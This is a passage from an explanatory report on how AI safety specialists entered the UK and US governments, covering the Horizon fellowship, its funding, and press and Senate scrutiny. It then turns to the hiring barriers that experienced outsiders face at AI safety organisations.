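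These lists don't show how much time, money or staff each subject gets. AISI could settle the question by publishing staff numbers for each team before and after February 2025. Until then, the best reading is that the name changed more than the work did. AISI mainly excluded the subjects that researchers call AI ethics, and kept the catastrophic risks that had worried the older safety community. Wallich also thinks the new name reflects a focus on larger-scale risks, though as a former AISI adviser he may be inclined to see it favourably.

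The security side has grown since then and is bringing in officials from other parts of government. In October 2026 Narayan announced that AISI would work with the National Cyber Security Centre on ways to contain incidents involving AI agents (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The government also plans to amend its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to cover "loss-of-control" risks, including the reporting of serious incidents and near misses. If Parliament agrees, the officials who run that reporting system will be working on one of AI safety's central problems, even if they have cyber security job titles.

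## How did AI safety people enter the US government, and how was it received?

Many AI specialists joined the US government from outside for a year or two at a time, and donors with ties to effective altruism paid some of their salaries. Many offices welcomed the help, but a senator and a newspaper investigated the arrangement. They documented a lot of shared funding and found that some fellows worked on policies that effective altruists tend to favour. They documented no case in which a donor told anyone in government what to do.

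### Routes into government

A specialist can enter the US government through a fellowship that a non-profit pays for, a temporary transfer under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), or an ordinary federal job.

| Route | Who pays | Who chooses the placement | Who directs the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Fellowship | Horizon, a non-profit | The fellow and the host office | The host office |
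| IPA transfer | The home employer, which the agency may repay | The agency and the home employer | The agency |
| Direct hiring | The agency | The agency | The agency |

The first two can overlap, because a fellowship in a federal agency may use the IPA as its legal basis.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets universities, non-profits and some other organisations lend staff to federal agencies. While on loan, these staff are subject to most of the conflict-of-interest laws that apply to federal employees. For example, they may not work on a matter that affects their own finances or those of the organisation that lent them. This rule does not cover that organisation's donors, who are the focus of most of the American complaints. Fellows in Congress are subject to House or Senate ethics rules instead.

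It is unclear how often agencies use these transfers. In 2022 Congress's auditor found that the Office of Personnel Management, which manages the federal civil service, lacked complete and accurate data on them, Axios reported.

### The Horizon Institute for Public Service

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit in Washington, runs the best-documented outside scheme. Its co-founder, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), Zwetsloot recalled that many applicants to CSET knew the technology very well but had no policy experience. He said these technical people couldn't get into policy work because it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI.

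Open Philanthropy, as Coefficient Giving was then called, incubated the Horizon fellowship and gave it almost $3 million for its 2022 class. The first class had 15 fellows working on AI or biosecurity, and Open Philanthropy published their names and earlier careers. Horizon then became a separate organisation and looked for other donors.

Horizon's later funding is harder to trace. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, gave it $11.8 million in 2023, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. But Cause IQ, a database of non-profits, lists only $3.9 million in contributions to Horizon from all donors that year. A grant spread over several years might explain the difference. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists 2024 contributions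 of $7.5 million through the National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million through Vanguard Charitable. Both manage donor-advised funds, which distribute money at their donors' suggestion, so these entries don't identify the original donors.

Horizon accepts no government or corporate funding, according to the grants site fundsforNGOs. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that it also turns away donors who appear to want to influence specific policy outcomes. This rule is sensible, but it can't exclude donors who keep quiet about their motives or who expect that more AI specialists in government will lead to policies they like.

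Applicants answer written questions, give interviews and references, and do a short paid work test. Those who get in receive part-time training from January to March, then approach the offices where they would like to work. Horizon makes introductions and helps with interviews, but each office decides whether to make an offer, and most fellows get several. Horizon's call for its next class, which appears in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026), gives these salaries, before a $17,000 stipend for benefits:

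| Level | Typical experience | Base salary for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Junior fellow | Under 3 years, no PhD | $78,000 |
| Fellow | At least 3 years, or a PhD | $130,000 |
| Senior fellow (new) | At least 12 years | $190,000 or more |

Junior fellows can only go to think tanks. The others can also go to Congress or a federal agency, usually for a year, with the possibility of a second.

Horizon therefore can't assign a particular person to a particular committee. But it does decide who enters the pool and what they learn first, and an office with a tight budget has an obvious reason to accept someone whose salary it doesn't have to pay.

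The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed more than 80 fellows between 2022 and January 2026, when it was training 35 more, its largest class so far, according to its job advert *Senior Program Associate (Accelerator & Fellowship)* (2026). In the advert, Horizon also credits its events, advice and headhunting with "many dozens" of job moves. Horizon reports that it moved over 150 professionals into technology policy in three years, which probably includes both fellows and these other moves. Many fellows went to think tanks and some work on biotechnology, so the figure isn't a count of AI safety people who joined the government.

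Most fellows seem to stay in policy. According to the 2026 call, over 90% of alumni moved into full-time policy or government roles. When Horizon had placed just over 50 fellows, Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation for donors, put the figure at 100%. The definition of these roles may have been broad, since Horizon included a graduate school among its alumni's destinations in its 2025 call. Horizon also selects people willing to work for public-sector pay in the long run, so some of them would probably have entered policy without the fellowship.

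### Ties to effective altruism and to government

There is no published count of how many fellows had ties to effective altruism, or of how many had already worked in government.

Horizon has clear institutional ties to effective altruism beyond its founding grant. The movement's opportunities board advertised the *2026 Horizon Fellowship* under global catastrophic risks. Zwetsloot and Horizon's senior director for programmes had both worked at CSET, whose founder, Jason Matheny, is well known in the movement and once sat on Horizon's advisory board.

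The fellows are more varied. A source close to Horizon told the Washington Examiner that some are sceptical of effective altruism, and some have published essays against its more apocalyptic claims about AI. Horizon says it does not screen applicants for ideology. Zwetsloot's examples of their work in 2023 included checking AI tools for equity and studying technology infrastructure in Africa. One fellow helped run the health department's free Covid test and mask programme. University careers offices also advertise Horizon's programmes, so people can hear about them without knowing any effective altruists.

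Most fellows were probably new to government, because the main fellowship is meant for people starting a career in public service. Horizon says it has helped engineers, historians, lawyers and doctors enter public service. Aurelia Attal-Juncqua, in the first class, came from the National Academies, which advise the government but are not part of it. Georgetown University's *Horizon Fellow Brian O'Neil ('25) Enters the Policy World* says that O'Neil worked in biotechnology before taking a master's degree. He then joined a think tank as a fellow, with a placement in the executive branch to follow. None of these fellows would count as a civil servant until they took a permanent government job.

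### Politico and the Cruz letters

The first big public attack was Bordelon's Politico article *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, published in October 2023. Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Bordelon (2023) argued that their network was putting an AI apocalypse at the top of the agenda, which might crowd out other concerns and benefit the leading AI companies. In Fortune's AI newsletter, Lazzaro (2023) described Open Philanthropy as "covertly wielding influence". "Covertly" is too strong, since Open Philanthropy had named the first class of fellows on its website. But someone dealing with a fellow in a Senate office might not have known who was paying that fellow's salary.

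Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, took up the complaint in July 2024. The committee's *Sen. Cruz Opens Investigation into Big Tech Funding Salaries* announced letters to the Commerce Department, the Federal Trade Commission, the National Science Foundation and the Department of Transportation.

In a letter to the Commerce Department, published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz questioned how agencies had done so much work on President Biden's executive order on AI with so few new hires. The order had given agencies more than 100 tasks. By April 2024 they had finished all those due within 180 days but had hired only 150 people into AI roles. Cruz suggested that staff borrowed under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) might have done the work. This was a fair question, but the letter also mentions other ways to meet the deadlines,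 such as pausing projects or giving existing employees extra duties.

Cruz's evidence about funding came mostly from the press. The letter cites a New York Post article for the claim that Moskovitz was paying fellows in AI roles at the National Security Council, the Defense Department and the Commerce Department. It then concludes that large AI companies were shaping policy "from the inside", which conflates a company with a person who made money from one. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, so the worry about a financial interest had some basis. But the letter didn't mention that investment or identify any decision that a fellow had changed.

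Cruz had a stronger case about records. Agencies don't have to report IPA transfers to the Office of Personnel Management, so outsiders can't easily find out who is working where and who pays them. Cruz asked the Commerce Department to name everyone on such a transfer, describe their work and supply the written agreements by 15 July. The answers would settle much of the argument, but no reply seems to be public.

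Cruz widened the dispute with two more letters. In September he asked Matheny, by then head of the RAND Corporation, a large think tank, to explain RAND's role in drafting the executive order, according to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role* (2024). He later asked the attorney general to investigate whether foreign organisations, in particular Britain's GovAI, should have registered as foreign agents before lobbying on AI, as the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024) announced.

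Cruz did not deny that the government lacked expertise. He said that Congress "doesn't know what the hell it's doing" on AI, and Founders Pledge uses the remark to support its case for Horizon.

### The Washington Examiner's investigations

In its autumn 2025 investigation of Horizon, the Examiner looked for links between fellows and particular policies. It concentrated on export controls, which limit sales of advanced chips to China and which many effective altruists support. Horizon's own profiles mentioned two fellows who had worked on these controls. One had supported export controls at the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and the other had researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both then received offers to stay in government.

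The Examiner also reported that Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, had hosted a fellow before introducing the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. Banks's office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped to shape the bill. The article shows that fellows worked on policies effective altruists like, but not that they changed anyone's mind. National security hawks support export controls for their own reasons, and an office that already favoured the controls might well choose a fellow who knew about chips.

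Horizon replied that it takes no policy positions and that fellows' work is "entirely driven by their host organization". The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, which makes it hard to describe the scheme as partisan. But this split doesn't answer the objection about donors, because a donor can have the same interest in both parties.

Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told the Examiner that having AI industry staff in Congress to work on AI laws "is a conflict of interest". If Horizon takes no corporate money, "industry" doesn't describe its funding, although some fellows have come straight from big AI companies. Stretton's point doesn't depend on proof that a fellow changed a law. Conflict-of-interest rules exist because it is hard to tell afterwards whether someone's judgement was biased.

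The second investigation, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), used documents from a freedom of information request. The documents show that Matheny, who held senior White House posts from March 2021 to June 2022, brought in Ben Buchanan from CSET through an IPA transfer to help with AI policy. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021 and was almost its only funder. Buchanan then played a leading part in restricting chip exports to China. Anthropic, in which Moskovitz had invested, later urged the Trump administration to keep those restrictions.

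Buchanan's influence on policy is well documented, but the donor's is not. Georgetown paid Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed the university every month, so taxpayers paid for his White House work. Anthropic wrote its letter after Biden had left office, and the letter shows that the company liked the policy, not that it had asked for it. The Examiner concedes that donors often support people who already agree with them. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had "scrupulously complied with all legal and ethics rules" and answered only to Biden and senior White House staff. He also said that Trump had used the IPA to hire AI experts too.

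A remark by Matheny in the Examiner's first article is a better example of influence. He told an internal RAND meeting in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed new export controls" and a forthcoming executive action. Matheny was in a position to know, although as RAND's head he had every reason to emphasise its importance. His remark concerns RAND's research rather than Horizon's fellows, and governments routinely ask think tanks for analysis.

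### The US AI Safety Institute

The Commerce Department set up the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), its agency for measurement and technical standards. It hired Paul Christiano directly to lead the safety work. In early 2024, before the appointment was official, VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over it. They reportedly feared that Christiano's ties to effective altruism and longtermism would compromise the institute's objectivity, and one source said NIST had rushed the hiring.

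The report cited at least two anonymous sources "with direct knowledge of the situation" but did not specify whether they worked at NIST or name anyone who had threatened to leave. The department confirmed Christiano and four other leaders in April, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024). There seems to be no public record of anyone resigning over the appointment. The evidence for a revolt is weak, though some staff may well have been angry.

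Divyansh Kaushik of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy non-profit, told VentureBeat that Christiano was "extremely qualified" for tasks in Biden's order such as studying chemical and biological dangers. Kaushik also understood why NIST's scientists might be uneasy. They were used to carefully measuring things that already existed, and the new institute would have to test for hypothetical risks. That objection would apply to any head of AI safety, with or without ties to effective altruism.

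According to *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026), the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and moved its emphasis away from safety. By October 2026 it had a third name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It still tests advanced models, but it has had trouble keeping a leader. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days. The next, Chris Fall, resigned in July, and the head of NIST has been acting director since.

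The centre's budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress began asking why in August.

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the US AI testing centre to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Critics fear the White House could alter or suppress findings that the AI industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

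Cause IQ lists Kratsios, the Trump official now helping to run the government's AI testing, as a board member of Horizon, which received seed money from Open Philanthropy. Using some critics' method, one could therefore connect him to Open Philanthropy. The connection would be accurate, but readers could learn very little from it about what he thinks or who influences him.

### After the federal job cuts

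The administration also put many experienced officials on the job market. *2025 in review* (2026), by the Partnership for Public Service, a non-profit that supports the civil service, describes mass layoffs and the "wholesale decimation of federal agencies". Some of those who left must know how to draft a rule, run an inspection or get two departments to cooperate, skills that a field full of young researchers tends to lack. But there is no count of how many have moved into AI safety, or even applied, so we can only infer that the cuts have increased the supply of entrants.

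Several programmes would suit experienced professionals moving into AI policy. Horizon's Career Accelerator, which started in 2025, offers nine months of part-time mentoring, training and help with applications. It welcomes people with policy careers who now want to work on AI, according to the La Follette School's *Apply by 6/21 for Horizon's AI policy Career Accelerator (virtual Sept-May)*. Participants can ask for up to $100,000 to support a career move, but most must get far less, because the first two cohorts had more than 60 people and about $400,000 in grants, an average of less than $7,000 each. In January 2026 Horizon planned to expand to 100 to 150 participants a year and more than $1 million in grants. GovAI's *DC Winter Fellowship 2027* is open to experienced professionals from neighbouring fields and emphasises work with both parties.

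Horizon's AI Rapid Response Fellowship is aimed even more directly at people who know government. It places them in executive branch offices as quickly as possible to work on AI security, and prefers applicants who hold or have held a security clearance. *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (Ogar, 2026) lists pay of $170,000 to $200,000 or more for fellows and at least $250,000 for senior fellows. In 2023 Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that fellowships attracted people who wouldn't later accept a government salary. Horizon seems to have decided that speed and experience are now worth that risk. An official who lost a federal job in 2025 could in principle have returned to a federal office in 2026, with a philanthropic donor paying the salary.

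Horizon has also built closer ties with the right. In August 2026 it was due to hold a three-day workshop in Washington with the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that runs a Conservative AI Policy Fellowship. Harvard University's *AI Innovation & Security Policy Workshop* reports that the 2025 workshop had 42 participants. Some now work at or are affiliated with the White House science office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. Past workshops have attracted military personnel, lawyers and engineers, and the 2026 programme covered subjects from export controls to free speech and child protection. The agenda is much broader than preventing a catastrophe, so not everyone who attends is entering AI safety.

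The government's own recruitment scheme, the US Tech Force, is far larger than any of these. According to Euronews (2025), it aimed to bring in about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, in a pilot beginning in spring 2026. Its purpose is to modernise the government and help America win the race for AI dominance, so perhaps only a few recruits will work on safety. Participating technology companies can also lend the scheme experienced staff to train and mentor recruits, which gives those companies a more direct link to government than Horizon's donors have.

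## What happens when experienced outsiders apply?

Experienced outsiders who apply for AI safety jobs often spend months on forms and tests, and many never learn whether they lacked a skill or just didn't sound like an insider. The most detailed evidence comes from two small interview studies published on the EA Forum in 2026. They show a lot about how employers turn away good candidates, but can't show how often it happens.

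### The two interview studies

For the earlier study, researchers asked employers about "generalists", a loose term for people who run operations, build organisations or manage research. They approached around 20 organisations, completed seven interviews, two of them with the same person, and received one written reply. The findings therefore rest on the views of about seven people, mostly at field-building and governance organisations.

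The follow-up study added 25 interviews: 18 with experienced professionals who were seriously trying to enter AI safety, and 7 with organisation leaders or talent specialists. The professionals averaged 15 years' experience, in fields such as law, technology, healthcare and government. Thirteen people described the move into AI safety as the most complicated career change they had ever made.

The two studies are good evidence of what can go wrong when outsiders apply, but it is hard to estimate from them how often it does. Most of the professionals came forward because of the first article, which argued that outsiders struggle to get in, so people with a bad experience were probably more likely to respond. The follow-up also didn't separate those who had found a job from those still looking. Uladzislau Linnik, who worked on both studies, was trying to make the same move and is co-launching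 a project to fill the gap they describe.

### Hundreds of applicants and empty posts

One organisation in the follow-up study received 670 applications for a single special projects post. Yet organisations say they need more people, and some leave posts empty for months. Many people outside the field are interested. *Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* describes a May 2026 appeal to laid-off technology workers that led to 27 calls within 24 hours.

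Employers disagree about how good the applicants are. One hiring manager routinely found at least 20 people per round who seemed ready to advance immediately. An account in *A plea to the laid off from an ex Googler* describes a "flood" of qualified candidates and the need to turn down good people. But *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026), a review of published writing on hiring in the field, reports that many generalist posts attract hundreds of applicants, almost none of whom meet expectations. For senior operations jobs, it describes a choice between "well-aligned juniors or unaligned seniors", where "aligned" means committed to the organisation's mission.

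These accounts may differ mainly over what counts as "qualified". Someone who has managed a large charity's finances can surely manage a small one's, but the employer may also want a person who already knows the field.

In *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, Nick (2026) asked why strong candidates can't find work on problems that are supposedly neglected. Conor Barnes, who manages the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that many applicants with great credentials lack "context", meaning knowledge of the field's organisations and ideas. Barnes added that organisations may not have enough management capacity to take on more staff.

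Nick answered that technology companies hired fast during the pandemic and trained people who weren't a perfect fit, because they really needed them. The example is imperfect, since many of those companies later made large layoffs. Nick's stronger reply was that if a lack of management is holding organisations back, they should be spending money on managers and training. Some of the people they reject have managed teams for years.

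### The fear of a bad hire

Seven of the professionals said employers were cautious about hiring. Some employers openly preferred to leave a post empty rather than risk hiring the wrong person, even though the field readily takes risks in grantmaking.

Small teams have good reasons to be cautious. 80,000 Hours' *High impact roles hire differently* points out that people at small organisations may quickly be promoted and gain decision-making power, which could go badly if they don't support the strategy. Someone who doesn't care much about the mission may also leave for better pay. A field-builder who posts as gergo (2025) writes in *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles* that funders can take a dismissal as a warning about the organisation.

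But work goes undone while a post is empty. Suppose an employer is planning for the next 24 months, and the best current candidate has a 70% chance of working out. Searching for another six months would raise that to 85%. Hiring now gives an expected 16.8 months of good work (70% of 24), and waiting gives 15.3 (85% of the remaining 18). But waiting also halves the chance of a bad hire, from 30% to 15%, so it is the better choice if a bad hire would do more damage than ten months of good work could offset.

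These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement depends partly on how much damage a bad hire can do. A bad chief of staff could easily do that much damage to a team of ten, while a bad events assistant probably couldn't. The example also assumes that a longer search leads to a better choice. If the extra interviews and tests barely improve the odds, the employer has lost six months for little benefit. There is reason to worry about this, because MATS has had trouble predicting mentors' ratings from its application form.

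### Tests, job descriptions and interviewers

One senior professional went through eight stages over eight months for a job managing a small team. The process included two work tests totalling eight hours, several interviews with leaders and a work trial. The candidate would have expected a less demanding process for a more senior job in another industry. Another candidate reached the final interview after weeks of tests and found that the interviewer didn't know their earlier work.

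Some candidates reach the late stages of hiring before the organisation cuts the role. Anaeli V., in *What happens after the career advice*, describes applying for dozens of operations roles over six months. This happened twice, once after a work trial and once after a final interview with the chief operating officer. Employers often pay for longer tests, but not for the many hours applicants spend on forms and preparation.

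Insiders have much the same trouble. In *Applying to EA orgs*, a recruiter recalls applying to 16 EA organisations and spending over 100 hours before getting a job, even though they had held four part-time roles in the movement. Long hiring processes affect both groups, but they are harder on someone with a demanding job and children than on a recent graduate. In-person tests that last several days also require travel, time off and sometimes a visa.

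Employers test people partly because they can no longer trust written applications. Several said that more applications were being written by AI, and that some CVs matched the job description suspiciously well. One recruiter spoke to applicants who couldn't discuss the experience on their own CVs. Another organisation found that people with impressive operations backgrounds did surprisingly badly in work trials, while a candidate with a less obvious background excelled.

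This is a good argument for work tests, which can help outsiders by giving an unknown candidate a chance to do better than a familiar one. It is a much weaker argument for eight hiring stages. The test also has to fit the job, and the follow-up study includes a work test that covered skills other than those in the job description.

Job descriptions themselves cause problems. Five interviewees said that organisations had combined all their unmet needs into one job. Four described titles and terms that don't match those used elsewhere, so a specialist searching for a familiar job might miss the advert. In the discussion of Marais (2026), *Experience of a 'generalist' transitioning into AI safety in 2026*, one applicant pointed out that a chief of staff sets strategy in some organisations and is essentially an administrative assistant in others.

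Writing a better advert is hard. Ben West, who was trying to hire generalists, explained in the same discussion that the word "senior" puts off talented young people. Inviting anyone who can do a task to apply mostly tests their confidence, and requiring people to have done it before excludes those whose experience is slightly different. West could ask trusted contacts for referrals instead, but acknowledged that this meant hiring only from a familiar circle.

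Candidates may then meet an interviewer who knows less about the job than they do. Eight accounts in the follow-up study describe interviewers who were still learning to assess candidates for operations, communications or programme management. Some were early in their careers, and some relied heavily on AI-written questions.

Abraham Rowe (2025), who has helped run several dozen hiring rounds for about 15 organisations, ranks choosing staff as an organisation's second most consequential decision, after choosing what to work on. But his *Recruitment is extremely important and impactful* says organisations are often willing to involve junior staff in it. An interviewer who has never run a finance team will struggle to judge an answer about running one, but can much more easily judge whether the candidate seems to know about AI safety.

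### Signals of fit

Five people involved in hiring independently described questions about candidates' values that really measured their familiarity with the community. The questions covered which events candidates had attended, which programmes they had done and whether they knew the right vocabulary. Nine candidates said they didn't know which signals mattered. Three organisations found it hard to interpret credentials from outside the field.

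To help newcomers, gergo listed what an applicant might need to know. The list includes around ten books, the history of effective altruism, and terms such as "s-risk" (a risk of suffering on a vast scale), "scout mindset" (wanting to see things as they are, even when the truth is unwelcome) and "inside vs. outside view" (reasoning from the details of a case, or from how similar cases turned out). A person could understand the danger from AI well without knowing most of this.

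David Kristoffersson, a hiring manager at a small AI safety group, replied that recruits should take AI risk seriously and understand ideas such as fast AI development, but that it didn't matter whether they knew the phrase "takeoff speed". An employer who expects recruits to know such terms can mistake a lack of context for a lack of commitment. The employer study suggests that this happens, and that employers can also make the opposite mistake, because a candidate who has picked up the language may care less than they appear to.

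How much an applicant's lack of context matters depends largely on how long it would take them to acquire it. Several employers thought a competent senior professional could learn enough for most generalist jobs in weeks, whereas professional judgement takes years to develop. One had hired a senior person with no AI safety experience to deal with outside institutions. The recruit learned enough in weeks and went on to do very well. A sceptical commenter doubted that this was usually possible without a lot of individual mentoring. Both could be right about different jobs, since an accountant needs little context and someone who decides which research to fund needs a great deal.

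Employers sometimes respond to this problem by hiring younger people. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* quotes a grantmaker who argued that it is usually better to hire someone young who shares the organisation's values, and give them time to learn, than someone experienced who may not share them. The grantmaker had also started young. Geoffrey Miller, commenting on gergo's post, said he had often encountered ageism in effective altruism, while Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50, had not.

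Employers also avoid judging strangers by hiring through personal connections. Most participants in the employer study said or implied that connections were the most common route into a job. gergo guessed that 30–50% of paid roles never go through an open hiring round. Barnes agreed, but put the figure at more than 80% for senior roles and about 20% for junior ones. Nobody has measured the actual share. If Barnes is roughly right, having no contacts matters most for the senior roles that experienced outsiders are seeking.

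Completing an EA fellowship used to reassure employers about a stranger's values. According to the employer study, this signal has weakened as AI safety has become more separate from EA, and nothing has reliably replaced it. As the field widens, employers could therefore rely even more on people they know, at least for a while.

### Former officials as applicants

Former officials also face a stereotype. One person who had spent more than 20 years in public health, mostly in American federal, state and local government, wrote that several people had said former government staff don't suit AI safety because they are "too rigid and rule-bound". The remarks came up in general conversations about changing careers and about particular projects, but never about a specific type of job. This is one person's account, and it's unclear whether any of the people who made the remarks had a say in hiring.

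The official replied that public health workers constantly have to design programmes for new problems without enough information or money. British officials such as Ilott and Burnikell, who worked on the Covid response before moving to AI, are another reason to doubt the stereotype. Some government jobs do reward caution and close attention to rules, but an employer can ask a candidate whether theirs did.

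Rejecting officials as a group would be especially odd in policy work. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* lists knowledge of how agencies and regulations work among the skills that governance jobs may need. It also cites unpublished data that suggest a shortage of experienced political operators.

At least one AI safety organisation has hired a former public servant from outside the community. Joping Chai, who manages people and operations at Apollo Research, had worked for Singapore's Public Service Division, according to *AI Safety Needs Generalists*. Chai had also worked for the online shopping company Shopee and for BCG X, the technology arm of a consulting firm, so Apollo wasn't hiring someone with only government experience.

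More former officials may soon apply. In the follow-up study, two people with over 25 years' experience each, one from government and one from international policy, knew groups of colleagues who were considering work in AI safety. Five interviewees linked the growing interest to public debate about AI and to job losses in government, non-profits and large technology companies. This is weak evidence that the American job cuts of 2025 have increased the number of experienced applicants, but it doesn't show that employers are hiring them.

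### What the applications cost

The follow-up study estimates how much time applicants spend on one vacancy. If 500 people each spend four hours, the total is 2,000 hours, of which 1,996 lead to no job. Even if AI produced 90% of the applications with almost no human effort, the other 50 people would still have spent 200 hours, or five full working weeks.

In *Rethinking application feedback*, Dinesh accounts for most applicants not getting past the first stage. Everyone spends two hours on the form, a tenth spend two more on an interview and two on a work test, and 2% spend another two on a final interview, for an average of 2.44 hours per applicant. Anaeli V. counts only the first form, at half an hour per applicant.

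| Estimate | Applicants | Average hours each | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up study | 500 | 4 | 2,000 |
| Dinesh's average, applied to 500 people | 500 | 2.44 | 1,220 |
| Anaeli V., first form only | 300 | 0.5 | 150 |

All three are assumptions rather than measurements. On the highest, applicants together spend about as long applying for the job as the person hired will spend doing it in the first year. Some of that time is useful, because applicants learn about the field and can reuse some of their answers. But on Dinesh's figures, more than 80% of it goes on the first form, which an employer may read for only a few minutes. Reported reading times ranged from 30 seconds to about five minutes, so sorting 500 applications would take between 4 and 42 hours.

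The burden also affects who stays. Marais, a freelance web designer, volunteered for AI safety organisations for six months while treating paid work "like a side project", and ended with promising leads but no contract. Seven of the 18 professionals in the follow-up study reached a point where they felt they couldn't keep going. One described "gates and keys and locks that you don't understand". Five turned to building something of their own, such as a consultancy.

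People who can afford to wait are not necessarily the best at the job. Some in the field defend the difficulty as a test of commitment, and a person who gives up a good salary for AI safety must care about it. But passing the test also depends on savings and family circumstances, and somebody with two children and a mortgage may care just as much.

*Thank you for your time*, a 2024 survey of 91 job seekers, found that 89% reported negative feelings about their search. The survey covered EA jobs in general and had no comparison group, so this figure may partly reflect how unpleasant job searches usually are. But the complaints about feedback and opaque decisions match those in the later interviews.

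### Proposals for fairer hiring

Seven people in the follow-up study wanted better feedback. Dinesh suggests automatically telling applicants how they ranked, so that someone in the top 5% would know to keep trying and someone in the bottom 10% could look elsewhere. A commenter objected that a middling rank doesn't tell people what to improve, and that employers have little reason to change a system that gives them a large pool of applicants while the applicants bear most of the burden. Still, feedback needn't take much effort. One organisation with over 1,700 applications told everyone who reached the work test that they were in the top 20.

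Rejection letters could also direct people to courses and advice, and *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* provides templates. In the discussion of Roman's *A complete overview of our AI safety talent pipelines*, a mid-career grantmaker recalled a detailed and kind rejection from Coefficient Giving that didn't mention these resources. The grantmaker learned about them from a college classmate who happened to work there, and an applicant without such a contact might well have given up.

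Anaeli V. proposes a shared application system in which candidates would answer common questions once. If they agreed, employers could also see how far they had got in other application processes and how they had done on work tests. Many forms already have a box for agreeing to share an application, but Anaeli V. ticked it every time and no other organisation ever got in touch.

People have suggested similar systems since at least 2022, but none seems to have lasted. One nearly got a major grant, but its prospective founder withdrew for personal reasons. Triplebyte, which offered technology companies a shared test for engineers, closed in 2023.

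A shared record could also do harm, because a bad score might count against a candidate everywhere. When employers test people separately, someone whom one employer misjudges can still impress the next. If there are more good candidates than jobs, as Anaeli V. concedes is possible, a shared system would save time without getting more of them hired.

80,000 Hours already runs a partial alternative, in which headhunters search a database of more than 16,000 candidates for employers. This spares candidates a lot of speculative applications. De Santis (2026), in *80,000 Hours is hiring for 6 roles*, reports 187 searches for 79 organisations in one quarter, and more than 40 placements since 2025. That is few placements for so many searches, but demand had grown recently and some searches may still lead to jobs.

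*A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* goes further and proposes approaching people who haven't thought of applying. Organisers would pick them by track record, invite them to a short workshop and then help with a grant and introductions. An event called Praxis has tried the first part of this with champion debaters. A commenter worried that brilliant debaters might "very persuasively convince us to pursue the wrong strategy", and doubted that organisers could tell beforehand who was committed.

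Short contracts address the fear of a bad hire more directly. A commenter on Marais's post suggested bringing in outsiders for tasks such as writing a communications strategy or reviewing legal templates. If the work is poor, the organisation loses a few weeks but doesn't have to dismiss anyone. Good work gives the outsider evidence that an AI safety employer can easily interpret. These contracts suit freelancers best, since few people will leave a permanent job for two months' work.

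The most ambitious model is the American government's former Presidential Management Fellowship. According to an interviewee in the follow-up study, people from any graduate discipline took a single national assessment of how well they could write, analyse a problem, make recommendations and communicate. Those who passed had what the interviewee called a "free ticket", which every federal agency recognised. They then had two paid years in which they and their agency could find out whether the job was a good fit.

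An AI safety version of the federal scheme would replace many overlapping first rounds of hiring with one, and would test general ability rather than familiarity with the community. But the federal scheme served a single employer, while AI safety has many small ones that disagree about what they want, and passing would help applicants little unless those employers agreed to accept the result. The test would also need adapting for people with 15 years' experience, who have already shown basic skills such as memo writing.

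The Horizon fellowship pays AI specialists while they prove themselves in government. A donor could do the same for former officials who want to join AI safety organisations. This would make it cheaper for employers to try them out, though employers would still have to find someone to supervise them.

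## Have newcomers changed how the community works?

AI safety researchers publish far more peer-reviewed work than they did in 2020, and leading figures speak to the public much more readily. The field's reliance on personal connections and a few funders seems to have changed less. It is hard to say how much newcomers caused these changes, because almost no one measured these habits before outsiders arrived, and some of the longest-standing insiders led the move to speak publicly.

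Six habits are at issue, and each made sense for a small group that most scientists ignored:

- Shared vocabulary: members use terms such as "x-risk" (existential risk), which save time among people who know them.
- Open argument on forums: people post ideas on LessWrong or the AI Alignment Forum, where other members quickly criticise them.
- Publishing without peer review: researchers put results online as soon as they are ready.
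- Trust through acquaintance: employers, funders and researchers rely on people they already know.
- Overlap of work and private life: colleagues are often also friends, housemates or partners.
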